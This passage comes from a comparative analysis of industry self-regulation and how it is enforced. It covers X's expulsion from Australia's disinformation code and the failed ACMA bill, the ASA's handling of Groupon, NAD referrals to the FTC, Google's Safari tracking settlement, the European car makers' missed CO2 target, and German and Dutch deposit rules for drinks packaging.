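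As a DIGI member, X benefited from the association's lobbying without having to follow the code. DIGI told eSafety that its members, who then included X, had "considerable concern" about a new online safety standard, which X later challenged in court. Expulsion from the code might have hurt X more if it had also lost its DIGI membership. But DIGI would have lost X's fees, and a strict rule tying membership to the code could have driven out members that had never signed it.

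### The bill to give ACMA powers

When the sub-committee ruled, the government was already trying to give ACMA the legal powers it lacked. In June 2023 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, had published a draft bill that largely followed ACMA's recommendations. The bill would keep the voluntary code and give ACMA further steps to take if the code failed. ACMA could first require companies to keep records and hand over information. It could then ask the industry for a new code, which ACMA would register and enforce. If that code also proved inadequate, ACMA could write a binding standard.

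The penalties rose with each step. iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* gives the maximum as A$2.75 million or 2 percent of global turnover, whichever was greater, for breaking a registered code, and A$6.8 million or 5 percent for breaking a standard. This escalation was close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, with one regulator in charge of most levels. The information powers would also have covered platforms outside the code, so X could not have escaped them by getting expelled.

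ACMA supported the revised 2024 bill mainly because of those information powers. It argued that without better data nobody could judge whether the voluntary code worked, and that companies had shown they would not supply the data unprompted. It also noted that three quarters of Australians said they were concerned about misinformation, up from 69 percent in 2022.

The conservative Coalition opposed the bill as censorship. Its shadow minister Michaelia Cash said it was "about the Albanese government silencing the Australian people", as quoted in the Albany Advertiser's *Misinformation laws dumped as Albanese Government realises it won't pass Senate*. The Greens objected that the bill exempted media owners such as Rupert Murdoch and left technology billionaires to decide what was true under ambiguous definitions. In *Greens call for Government to withdraw mis & disinformation Bill*, the party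 also said the bill would do little about bots, and asked for a legal duty on platforms to prevent harm.

Davis, who supported legislation, thought the fears for free expression were overstated in some cases but "not without foundation". The 2023 draft set no rules about which posts platforms had to remove, but it defined the content that an industry code would cover and tied ACMA's powers to the same definition. Davis proposed separating the code's scope from ACMA's powers. The code could then cover everything platforms do with content, including the government content that the draft exempted, while ACMA would check only that companies had working systems for accountability. An independent body could review the platforms' decisions about posts.

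The X case supports Davis's narrower version better than it supports the whole bill. To deal with X, ACMA would have needed powers to require a reporting tool that matched the company's own policy and to demand answers when the company stopped responding. Neither power requires an official to decide what is false. A misinformation standard backed by large fines is more troubling because it could encourage platforms to remove lawful posts, as could the EU's link between its code and the DSA.

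In November 2024, a year after the expulsion, Rowland abandoned the bill. In a statement quoted by AdNews, she said the government would not proceed and invited parliamentarians to work on other proposals. She had concluded from senators' public statements and her talks with them that there was "no pathway" through the Senate. The government had threatened the industry with legislation for more than a year without the votes to pass it.

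### The code since the bill failed

The bill's failure left DIGI's code as the "single instrument" governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia (UTS, 2025). The signatories had postponed a review of the code in 2024 because they did not know what would happen to the bill. DIGI opened the review on 30 September 2025. UTS (2025) reported in October that the primary question in the review's discussion paper was whether to drop misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation.

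That would be a large cut, because many people who share a false claim about voting believe it, and a platform often cannot tell who is lying. ACMA had asked the industry to cover both kinds of content when it first drafted the code. One response to the review, *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, argues strongly against the change. The industry may have felt freer to propose the change once the threat of legislation had gone, but in 2025 platforms were also shortening their promises in Europe, where a strong law existed. Consultation closed on 3 November, and DIGI's web page for the process, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), still gave no outcome in March 2026.

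Membership of the code has shrunk slightly. It had nine signatories in September 2024, after Twitch, a streaming service, and Legitimate, an AI tool for journalists, joined that year. A year later DIGI (2025) named eight, without Legitimate. By June 2026 Adobe had gone from the list too, judging by the seven companies in MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026), which did not include X. ACMA continues to ask for better figures. Its fifth report found that most of the seven had supplied a substantial share of Australian data but that the numbers were still hard to compare, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*.

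In November 2026 parliament passed a different law, the Digital Duty of Care, which resembles what the Greens requested two years earlier. The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026) describes it as replacing existing online codes with a general requirement to deal with harmful content. The main provisions listed in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) include risk assessments, protections for children and protection from "seriously harmful material and conduct". A false post about how to vote does not obviously fit that description, so the law may not let a regulator act on the kind of failure for which DIGI's sub-committee expelled X.

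## Advertising codes: Groupon in Britain and Google in the United States

Advertising regulators in Britain and the United States can pass cases to another body, which DIGI's sub-committee could not do with the X case. In December 2011 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which Britain's advertising industry funds, began sending complaints about the discount site Groupon to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the government's consumer regulator. Groupon signed formal undertakings to the OFT in March 2012 but paid no fine. That August, the FTC announced that Google would pay $22.5 million for misleading people who used Apple's Safari browser. One charge concerned Google's claim that it belonged to an industry group with a privacy code. The FTC could demand a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

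### The ASA's sanctions

The ASA dates from 1962. It rules on complaints, while the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members are trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media, writes the code, according to CAP's *How the system works*. A third body funds the system through a levy on advertising spending, so the ASA does not depend on membership fees from the companies it judges.

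Advertisers do not sign the code individually. CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures* explains that media owners and other members of the trade bodies refer to it in their terms for accepting advertising. An advertiser therefore cannot withdraw from the code as Twitter withdrew from the EU code. Staying silent, as X tried in Australia, does not help much either, because unreasonable delay in answering the ASA normally counts as a breach in itself.

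The first sanction is a published ruling. When the ASA's council finds a breach, the advertiser must change or withdraw the advertisement and promise in writing to comply. The ASA publishes its rulings every week, and CAP calls the resulting bad publicity the principal sanction. If the advertiser misses the deadline for doing so, CAP's compliance team may contact it. The team normally allows only 24 hours to comply, because the company could already have fixed the problem during the full investigation. When a breach is indisputable, the team can act without waiting for a ruling, and then usually allows up to five working days.

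If the offending claim is on the company's own website, there is no outside publisher to take it down. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can then name the company on a page of the ASA's website and, if necessary, place an advertisement about the breach in search results.

CAP can also deprive a company of places to advertise. Its "Ad Alerts" ask publishers either to check with CAP before accepting the company's advertisements or to refuse them. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to act swiftly when the compliance team asks them to remove an advertisement in clear breach. The disinformation codes have no similar sanction. A company that does not mind bad publicity may still need somewhere to advertise, and the sanction relies on other firms rather than on the company that broke the rules.

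Trade bodies can withdraw commercial privileges, such as the Royal Mail's discounts on bulk mail, and in exceptional cases expel a member. Persistent offenders may have to show CAP their advertisements before publication. A poster advertiser that seems to have provoked complaints to get publicity usually has to submit its posters for two years.

When none of this works, the ASA can refer a misleading advertisement to Trading Standards, the consumer-protection service of local government. ASA's *Compliance update* reports that the London borough of Camden has handled this work under a national contract, and describes referral as "a vital weapon" that the ASA does not often need. Trading Standards decides for itself whether to investigate, according to ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. It can ask the advertiser for an undertaking, a formal promise to stop. If the company refuses or breaks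 the promise, Trading Standards can seek a court injunction, and a company that defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court.

Its present powers over advertising come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and, for advertising aimed at businesses, from 2008 regulations. These laws do not cover everything in the code. CAP concedes that taste and decency are extremely difficult to judge in law, so a company that keeps running offensive posters will probably face pre-vetting rather than court action. The overlap is much greater for misleading claims. Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision* says that the code reflects consumer law so closely that a breach of one is probably a breach of the other. Trading Standards can therefore bring a case about the advertisement itself, without having to show that anyone broke a promise.

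The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which replaced the OFT, also enforces consumer law, and its powers are now much stronger. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of turnover (Mondaq) without going to court first (White & Case, *Hidden fees, real consequences*). It fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for failing to respond to a demand for information. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations under the new powers by October 2026. In the six months before that, the CMA settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million.

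Those figures cover all kinds of consumer cases. An advertiser that defies the ASA is still more likely to face Trading Standards, which has to go to court. The law also gives the ASA the first chance to act, because before public enforcers act, they should consider whether to encourage control by "established means" such as the ASA.

### Groupon, 2011 to 2021

Groupon sold vouchers for discounts at local businesses. Its British company, MyCityDeal Ltd, repeatedly broke the advertising code in 2011. That year the ASA upheld complaints in 11 formal investigations and resolved another 37 cases informally (ASA, 2011). *Groupon reaches terms with the OFT* (Pearse, 2012) describes an offer of £3,000 off cosmetic surgery, with a clock that gave buyers 24 hours to decide. Members of the public and a healthcare body complained, and the ASA found that the promotion breached the code's rules on social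 responsibility.

The ASA was correcting one offer at a time, while Groupon, by its own account, was running more than 250 offers a day in Britain. In December 2011 the ASA expressed "serious concerns" about Groupon's ability to follow the code and began sending the OFT any complaint about unclear conditions, unavailable offers or exaggerated savings. The ASA said the OFT was better placed to deal with problems in Groupon's trading practices generally.

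SCL's *OFT Action on Groupon Breaches* (2012) reports that the OFT opened its investigation in July 2011, five months before the ASA's referral. The ASA's file gave the OFT more evidence, but the case cannot show that a referral alone would have led the OFT to act. The OFT accepted undertakings from Groupon on 16 March 2012, about three months after the referral and eight months after opening the case.

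Out-Law News' *Groupon agrees to better trader diligence as part of consumer protection undertakings* lists three sets of regulations that the Office of Fair Trading relied on. None of them mentions enforcing a company's promise to follow the advertising code. The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations banned practices that fell below the care expected of a trader and led average consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. The Distance Selling Regulations let most online buyers cancel within seven days of delivery. The third set dealt with unfair terms in consumer contracts.

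Groupon gave the OFT six undertakings. It promised to use honest reference prices (the "before" prices used to calculate discounts) and to check realistically how many customers a merchant could serve. It also promised to show buyers all the limits on a deal before they paid, have evidence for health and beauty claims, use fair contract terms, and follow the regulations on refunds. Groupon had three months to make the changes and had to tell the OFT about complaints. If it broke an undertaking, the OFT could ask a court for an enforcement order.

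Groupon's public reply, which SCL reprints, was unusually frank about the causes. The company had originally accepted merchants' reference prices without checking them. Its European website could not easily run a 72-hour offer, so Groupon had run three 24-hour offers in a row, and the OFT concluded that this created a misleading sense of urgency. A ruling against a single advertisement would not have changed how the website worked. Groupon also said it had been checking reference prices since June 2011, before the OFT opened its case, so the undertakings probably did not cause every improvement.

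Groupon had three months to reform. During that time the ASA kept passing complaints to the OFT, after which the ASA was to handle new ones itself. MoneySavingExpert (2012) reported that by June 2012 Groupon's changes had satisfied the OFT, which was warning other daily-deal sites to review their practices. Up to this point the case closely followed Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid: the regulators escalated, the company complied, and routine supervision returned to the industry body.

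The improvement did not fully last. In April 2021 the CMA opened a new investigation into Groupon. The CMA's *Groupon commits to offer refunds and improve customer service* describes customers who never received their goods and sometimes got Groupon credits when the law entitled them to refunds. The CMA was also concerned about inaccurate descriptions and out-of-stock items. In August it warned Groupon of possible court action, and in October it announced that Groupon was "potentially in breach" of the 2012 undertakings.

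As a result, Groupon gave another set of undertakings, which the CMA's *Undertakings to the Competition and Markets Authority* places under the Enterprise Act 2002. These were more demanding and required Groupon to offer certain customers refunds within seven days, advertise the refunds on its homepage for 60 days, appoint a compliance officer and report regularly to the CMA.

Customers got money back within six months of the investigation's start, which was quick compared with the court cases in Australia and the EU. But the outcome was a weak deterrent. Groupon had apparently broken a formal promise to a public authority, which responded by obtaining a longer promise. At the time, the CMA could not fine Groupon for the original conduct. It would have had to win a court order and then show that Groupon had disobeyed the order too. The CMA's new powers largely remove this difficulty by letting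 it fine a company directly for a first breach of consumer law.

### How American advertising cases reach the FTC

The closest American equivalent of the ASA is the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Competitors bring most of its cases, and NAD starts about a fifth itself. It examines an advertiser's evidence and recommends changes to claims that the evidence does not support. The parties can appeal to a review board.

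NAD cannot compel a company to take part or to follow its recommendations. If a company refuses to do either, NAD refers it to the FTC and announces the referral. For example, Primally Pure, which had advertised its sun cream as a safer alternative to conventional sunscreens, did not send NAD a substantive response (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). LG Electronics decided not to comply with NAD's recommendations (Frankfurt Kurnit, *NAD to FTC*).

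BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the outcomes of the 143 cases that NAD closed that year.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claims | 6 |
| Claims to be changed or dropped | 58 |
| Some claims supported, others to be changed or dropped | 28 |
| Closed administratively | 19 |
| Compliance check without referral | 20 |
| Compliance check ending in referral | 4 |
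| Other referrals | 8 |

NAD therefore referred 12 cases, or about 8 percent. The other 92 percent is not a compliance rate, because the total includes administrative closures and companies that had nothing to correct. Of the 24 compliance checks, in which NAD returns to a company it has already ruled on, one in six ended at the FTC. That figure is more informative, but the checks tend to involve companies whose compliance somebody doubts, so the rate of defiance among all advertisers is probably lower. Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by a law firm that regularly appears before NAD, describes voluntary compliance as improving.

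A large company can remain in this process for a long time. In January 2025, NAD decided AT&T's challenge to T-Mobile's wireless plan advertising. It checked compliance in October and again in December, when it also referred a separate AT&T challenge against T-Mobile to the FTC.

It is harder to establish what the FTC does next. Its lawyers routinely tell conferences that NAD cases "go to the top of the pile". Frankfurt Kurnit reports that an analysis presented at one such conference found that the FTC does pursue referrals, though not necessarily through formal enforcement. NAD's list of cases shows which companies were referred to the FTC but not what happened there, so a company can learn little from it about the odds of a penalty. The FTC clearly supports self-regulation in general. Mark Meador, one of its commissioners, has called it "better for everyone than government regulation",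 and Davis+Gilbert expects the FTC to remain an important backstop (*Inside NAD 2025*, 2025).

NAD has begun to apply the same procedure to advertising for AI products. In 2025 it reviewed advertisements for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence, accepted some claims and asked for changes to others. In one AI case it objected to a productivity claim because the supporting study had measured only whether people felt more productive. All of these claims were about what a product could do for its buyers. A developer's pledge to test a model for dangerous abilities may never appear in an advertisement, in which case NAD would have nothing to review.

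### Google and the Safari browser

The FTC can also act over a broken code without waiting for the industry body to refer the case, as it did with Google over a statement on a help page. Advertising networks use cookies, small files in a person's browser, to follow people from site to site. Google offered an opt-out from the tracking cookie of its DoubleClick advertising network, but told Safari users that they did not need it. Safari blocked most such cookies by default, and Google said that leaving the browser's settings alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing" (FTC, 2012).

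Google then bypassed Safari's default by using a narrow exception for people who submitted a form. When a Safari user visited Google or a site in its advertising network, Google's code sent the browser a signal that the person was submitting a form, and Safari accepted a temporary DoubleClick cookie. Once Safari had accepted one cookie from DoubleClick's domain, it accepted all of them, including the tracking cookie. The FTC alleged that this continued for several months in 2011 and 2012. Google called the tracking inadvertent and said it had collected no names, addresses or credit card data, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Backs $22.5M Google Settlement Over Safari* (2012). It settled without admitting liability.

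Under the FTC's policy on deception, a statement breaks the law if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Google's help page was easy to challenge because it made a definite factual claim that an outsider could check against the code, and people who believed it had no reason to use the opt-out.

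The charge about the industry code rested on Google's membership in the Network Advertising Initiative, a group of online advertising companies. Google had truthfully told the public that it was a member. As the FTC pointed out when it announced the case, the group requires its members to follow a code of conduct, which includes disclosing how they collect and use data. A consumer who read that Google was a member could therefore reasonably assume that it followed the code. That assumption was false, because Google tracked Safari users after telling them it would not. The FTC did not need authority to enforce the code itself, because it was charging Google with misleading the public about its own conduct.

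Google faced a penalty because its statements to Safari users broke an FTC order that was only months old. The order arose from Buzz, a social network that Google launched in early 2010. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC about Buzz's handling of personal data, and the case ended in October 2011 with a consent order, a settlement with legal force. EPIC's *FTC Fines Google $22.5 Million for Privacy Violations* (2012) explains that the order forbade Google to misrepresent how far it protected the privacy and security of personal information, and required independent privacy audits for 20 years. The order also forbade false claims about complying with privacy programmes, including those run by industry.

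Without the Buzz order, the FTC could have sought much less from Google. The FTC Act generally provides no civil penalty for a company's first deceptive statement. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek penalties only if the company breaks that order. In 2012 the FTC could also ask a court to make a company give up its gains or repay consumers, but the people Google tracked had paid nothing, so their losses would have been hard to express in money. The Supreme Court removed that option in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A company with no order against it can therefore often break a public promise once and receive only an order not to do it again.

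Groupon, like Google, had made a formal commitment to a public authority after its first offence. Google's breach of its order led straight to a penalty, ten months after the FTC had finalised the order, while Groupon's apparent breach of its British undertakings led to further negotiation.

The settlement also required Google to disable the cookies (JURIST, *Google to pay FTC $22.5 million fine for misrepresenting privacy protections*, 2012). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, opposed the deal in court. A federal judge rejected its arguments and approved the settlement on 16 November 2012, which the FTC (2012) called "a clear victory for consumers and privacy".

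The $22.5 million penalty was a record for the FTC but small for Google, which took in that much roughly every five hours in 2011, when its revenue was about $37.9 billion. The law would have allowed a larger penalty. The maximum at the time was $16,000 per violation, so some 1,400 violations would have been enough to reach $22.5 million, although a court might have disagreed with the FTC about how to count them.

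eWeek's *Google $22.5M Settlement With FTC Over Privacy Criticized by Industry Group* reports a warning from Jon Leibowitz, the FTC's chairman, that companies which break their promises will pay many times what it would have cost to comply in the first place. To comply, Google only had to leave Safari's default setting alone or correct its help page. But complying would also have cost Google advertising income, and the settlement did not make it hand over what it had earned from tracking Safari users.

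## European car makers miss their carbon dioxide target, 1998 to 2009

Unlike Groupon and Google, which each answered for their own conduct, European car makers made a collective promise that no single company could break. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre by 2008. The 2008 average was 152 grams, and no company paid a penalty. The European Commission had threatened to legislate if the industry failed. In February 2007 it announced that it would, and binding targets for individual manufacturers began to apply in 2012.

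### The commitment and the threat

Eleven manufacturers supported the commitment, among them BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) reprints its text. The target meant a cut of about 25 percent from 1995 levels, roughly 70 percent of the reduction needed to meet the EU's own goal of 120 grams. Governments hoped to achieve the rest with taxes and fuel-economy labels. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, later promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

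In return, ACEA expected the EU not to regulate fuel consumption or CO2 as long as the industry kept its commitment. The European Parliament had objected in principle to a voluntary agreement and wanted legal limits. The threat of legislation therefore had political support from the start, unlike the Australian government's later threat to regulate misinformation.

In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, judged mainly against an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. It would not act if it was satisfied that ACEA could not be held accountable for the failure. Parliament and the national governments would still have to pass any proposal. The agreement had no trigger clause, a rule fixed in advance that imposes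 a stated consequence when an industry misses its target.

The 2003 range of 165 to 170 grams was too easy to serve as a warning. ACEA had insisted that it was not "a commitment of any sort", and then reached it in 2000, three years early. An industry within that range in 2003 would still have needed to cut emissions by 3.0 to 3.5 percent a year to reach 140 grams, which was faster than ACEA managed in any year up to 2007. ACEA had defended the range by predicting that progress would start slowly and speed up as new technology and cleaner fuels spread, but progress was fast at first and then slowed.

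### When the miss became predictable

The averages below are in grams per kilometre. Those for 1995 to 2007 come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009), and those for the last two years come from its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The final column uses the Commission's method, which divides the remaining percentage cut by the number of years left.

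| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | Yearly cut ACEA still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 196 | 197 | 1.9% |
| 1996 | 183 | 193 | 199 | 2.0% |
| 1997 | 180 | 188 | 203 | 2.0% |
| 1998 | 178 | 189 | 202 | 2.1% |
| 1999 | 174 | 187 | 194 | 2.2% |
| 2000 | 169 | 183 | 191 | 2.1% |
| 2001 | 165 | 178 | 187 | 2.2% |
| 2002 | 165 | 174 | 183 | 2.5% |
| 2003 | 163 | 172 | 179 | 2.8% |
| 2004 | 161 | 170 | 168 | 3.3% |
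| 2005 | 160 | 167 | 167 | 4.2% |
| 2006 | 160 | 162 | 165 | 6.3% |
| 2007 | 157 | 159 | 162 | 10.8% |
| 2008 | 152 | 154 | 152 | – |
| 2009 | 145 | 143 | 142 | – |

ACEA kept pace until 2001 and then nearly stalled. After seeing the 2002 figures, it warned that further progress would be far harder and could be costly, Just Auto reported. The European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA's Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005), written jointly with the association, records that as of October 2004 ACEA "no longer wishes to confirm" the concluding statement of earlier reports. It also describes ACEA as "fully in line" with its commitment.

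When the Commission published that report in June 2005, it still considered ACEA and JAMA on track. An anonymous EU source soon told Just Auto that European makers would end up at 145 to 148 grams, and that this was "pretty common knowledge within the commission" but politically incorrect to say. Even that forecast was too optimistic. By August 2006 the Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006) was calling the widening gap "a cause of concern". ACEA needed to cut emissions by 3.3 percent a year but had cut them by about 1.2 percent in the latest year.

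The miss was therefore predictable by late 2004, more than two years before the Commission decided to legislate. Slow monitoring contributed to the delay. The August 2006 report covered 2004, and the next one, covering 2005 to 2007, did not appear until January 2009, after the target year had ended. But the joint report of 2004 contained enough evidence to justify preparing a law, so missing data can explain only part of the delay.

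ACEA finished 12.3 grams over its target, having made a little under three quarters of the cut it promised. JAMA and KAMA came within 3 grams of their targets in 2009, helped by a financial crisis that changed which cars people bought.

### Why no company was in breach

ACEA, the trade association that made the promise, builds no cars itself. Its members had only "agreed to make every endeavour to contribute", and the Commission, in its recommendation, asked them to reach 140 grams "collectively". Nobody divided the target among them, so a manufacturer could sell heavier and more powerful cars every year without breaking any figure it had accepted. The EU's 2005 rule on misleading claims about codes would not have helped much, because no manufacturer had made a firm commitment of its own.

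The agreement also made it hard to see which companies were responsible, because official monitoring reports could not give individual companies' results, "to avoid competition being distorted". Transport & Environment, a Brussels campaign group, used commercial sales data instead for *How Clean is Your Car Brand?* (2006). Auto Service World's *Automakers Falling Short of Euro Standards Says Watchdog* reports that three quarters of the 20 major brands were behind the necessary pace. Volkswagen was improving at less than half the required rate, while Renault, a direct competitor, was on track. The comparison could embarrass Volkswagen, but it gave no authority legal grounds to act against the company.

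A collective target also weakens the threat of legislation, even when the industry believes the threat. If a manufacturer with a tenth of the market cuts its average emissions by 10 grams per kilometre, the industry's average falls by only 1 gram. That manufacturer bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit if the industry avoids regulation. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the cuts to the others. A target for each company removes most of this problem, because each company's compliance then depends on its own cuts.

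The commitment originally covered Rover as part of BMW. After Rover left ACEA, the association said it could not take responsibility for Rover's emissions up to 2008.

### The law that replaced the promise

In *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007), the European Commission wrote that it considered legislation necessary because "the voluntary agreement did not succeed." It proposed a law in December 2007, which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* on 23 April 2009.

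The regulation aimed for a fleet average of 130 grams and gave each manufacturer its own target, which depended on the weight of its cars:

Target = 130 + 0.0457 × (average weight in kg − 1,372)

A company whose cars weighed 100 kg more than the reference weight could thus emit about 4.6 grams more. Manufacturers could form pools to meet a joint target, and smaller ones could apply for easier terms. From 2011, the Commission had to publish every manufacturer's target and result each year, which ended the secrecy of the 1998 agreement.

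A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay an "excess emissions premium" for each car. From 2012 to 2018 the first gram cost €5 per car, the second €15, the third €25 and every further gram €95. Consider a manufacturer that registered 500,000 cars in 2015, with an average weight of 1,472 kg. Its target was 134.57 grams. If its cars averaged 140.57 grams, it was 6 grams over, and the calculation went as follows:

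5 + 15 + 25 + (3 × 95) = €330 per car, or €165 million in total

From 2019 every excess gram cost €95, so the same excess came to €570 per car, or €285 million. At the earlier rates, ACEA's 12.3-gram miss in 2008 would have cost its members about €930 per car, though companies facing such a bill would probably have behaved differently.

The penalties were severe, but the 130-gram target did not cover all new cars until 2015, three years later than the Commission had wanted. Lawmakers counted only 65 percent of each manufacturer's cars in 2012, 75 percent in 2013 and 80 percent in 2014. The European Parliament said this was to respect the industry's production cycles. The first step required little change, since the Commission calculated that across the industry 65 percent of the cars registered in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams. The law also set a target of 95 grams for 2020.

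The Commission carried out its threat, but the companies that had fallen behind paid nothing for the years before 2012. Ayres and Braithwaite warn about this kind of delay without penalty, which in this case lasted more than a decade.

### Who was responsible for heavier cars?

Carmakers said they could not force buyers to give up sport utility vehicles and powerful engines, Just Auto reported. They also blamed safety rules, because stronger bodies and extra equipment make a car heavier. In the 2004 joint report, ACEA complained more generally of a weak economy, falling real prices and "a mounting regulatory burden".

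Heavier cars did contribute to the miss. In the fifteen countries that the agreement covered, the average new car gained about 210 kg between 1995 and 2007, after adjustment for a change in the definition of weight. On the scale that lawmakers chose in 2009, that gain corresponds to almost 10 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which is most of the amount by which ACEA missed its target. The scale was a political compromise, so this is only a rough estimate.

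The claim that the extra weight was outside the manufacturers' control is less convincing. Renault and Volkswagen sold cars in the same markets under the same safety rules, yet Renault cut its emissions by twice as much. The Commission had noted in 1998 that manufacturers can shift demand through their product policy and marketing. In 2007 it observed that cars had become "significantly bigger and more powerful" while prices had risen less than inflation. Manufacturers had apparently used part of their technical progress to add size and power when they could have used it to save fuel.

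ACEA had also undermined its own defence by agreeing with the Commission, in a joint review of the period up to 2003, that the assumptions behind its promise had held and that nothing in its operating environment had prevented it from meeting its commitment. The review does not cover the commitment's last five years, but progress had already slowed by 2003.

The industry had stronger grounds for complaining about governments. The Commission admitted that fuel-economy labels had produced no visible effect, and the member states had not adopted its 2005 proposal to link car taxes to CO2. Higher taxes on cars that burn more fuel would have made the target easier to reach. But ACEA had accepted in 1998 that it could reach 140 grams without additional tax measures.

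### Progress before and after the law

Official figures improved about three times as fast once legislation was on the way. The EU average for all new cars fell from 172.2 grams in 2000 to 158.7 in 2007, or 1.2 percent a year. By 2014 it was 123.4 grams, according to Transport & Environment's *How clean are Europe's cars 2015* (2015), or a fall of 3.5 percent a year from 2007. The fleet as a whole met the 2015 target a year early, although Honda, Suzuki and Hyundai had not yet done so.

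The law probably accounts for some of the fall in emissions, but not all of it. Emissions fell by 3.3 percent in 2008, before the law existed, which the European Parliament describes as the largest relative drop since monitoring began. The cars had not become substantially smaller, so technology must have contributed. Manufacturers may have been preparing for the regulation that the Commission had already proposed. The economic crisis also helped, as did government payments for scrapping old cars in 2009. Transport & Environment's *How clean are Europe's cars 2013* (2013) shows a further fall of 2.5 percent in 2012, which was slower than during the crisis but about twice the rate of the early 2000s.

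All these figures come from laboratory tests, which overstated the real gains. Shortly before ACEA's 1998 commitment, a new test procedure had raised measured emissions by an average of 9 percent, although cars on the road emitted no more than before. A binding limit gives manufacturers a stronger reason to design cars that do well in the test, and the gap between test results and real driving widened after 2007. If cars emitted 15 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2007, and 35 percent more in 2014, their real emissions fell by about 1.3 percent a year, compared with the official 3.5 percent. Article 13 of the regulation required the Commission to review the test by 2014 and propose changes so that it would "reflect adequately the real CO2 emissions behaviour of cars", but the penalties took effect in 2012, based on the old test.

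## Drinks packaging in Germany and the Netherlands: penalties fixed in advance

Unlike the European car makers' agreement, the German and Dutch arrangements for drinks packaging had trigger clauses. Each government gave drinks makers a target and said that missing it would lead to a compulsory deposit, which customers pay on a container and get back when they return it. The German industry first missed its target in 1997, and the deposit began in January 2003. The Dutch government decided in April 2020, before its own deadline, to require a deposit on small plastic bottles, and this began 14 months later.

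### Dutch covenants

The Netherlands has long used covenants, written agreements negotiated between government and industry, mainly on environmental matters. A minister usually signs for the state, often together with the provinces, municipalities and water boards that issue permits to factories. A trade association signs for its industry, and individual companies often sign too. The companies' signatures matter because an association cannot normally commit its members without their authority.

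A covenant is a contract in civil law if the parties made definite promises and meant to be bound, and either side can then ask a court to enforce it. The parties can avoid this by describing the covenant as a declaration of intent or by stating in it that no court can enforce it.

Permits can supply the pressure that such a covenant lacks. Under the industry covenants of the 1990s, a company typically drew up an environmental plan, and the permitting authority relied on that plan when it set the company's permit conditions. If a company did not join, or signed but did not keep its commitments, the authority could write stricter requirements into its permit. The authority had to justify them on environmental grounds, and the company could appeal. But a factory gained little by leaving a covenant, because it still needed a permit.

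Permits are much less useful against litter, since a bottling plant can obey every condition while its customers drop the bottles in a canal. For packaging, the Dutch government can also bind companies that stay out of an industry agreement by declaring the agreement generally binding. Staatsblad's *Besluit maatregelen kunststof drankflessen* (2020), the decree behind the bottle deposit, describes an agreement of this kind, under which producers and importers owe a fee to a joint packaging fund. That deals with companies that refuse to pay. To make the industry as a whole meet a target, the government threatened to introduce a deposit, an approach Germany had tried almost thirty years earlier.

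### Germany's refillable quota

Germany's Packaging Ordinance of 1991 required sellers to charge a deposit on single-use drinks containers, but exempted those who joined a nationwide collection scheme. For beer, mineral water and several other drinks, the exemption lasted only while refillable containers held at least 72 percent of the market. Drinks makers had not signed a code, but they faced a similar choice between working together to keep the refillable share up and accepting regulation.

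*Dosenpfand und Kreislaufwirtschaft* (Adamski, 2002) explains how the deposit was triggered. The government had to publish the share of drinks sold in refillable packaging every year. If the share fell below 72 percent, the government had to carry out a follow-up survey. If the survey confirmed the shortfall, the deposit took effect six months after the government published the result, without another vote in parliament. It applied to the types of drink whose refillable share was below its 1991 level.

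The threshold was roughly the market share that refillables already had in 1991. The share rose to 73.6 percent in 1993, then fell to about 71.3 percent in 1997, when it officially missed the threshold for the first time. The table divides the next five years into stages, using dates from Adamski and from the German federal government's *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung* (2004), which explains the history of the rule.

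| Stage | Period | Months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Government compiles and publishes the 1997 share | January 1998 to January 1999 | 13 |
| First follow-up survey | February 1999 to January 2000 | 12 |
| Survey result remains unpublished | February 2000 to June 2002 | 29 |
| Notice period after publication | July to December 2002 | 6 |

The planned follow-up survey and notice period account for only 18 of the 60 months. Almost half the delay came between the end of the survey and the publication of its result. The rule was weak here because the final countdown started when the government published a figure, whatever the industry had done by then, so anyone who could delay publication could also delay the deposit.

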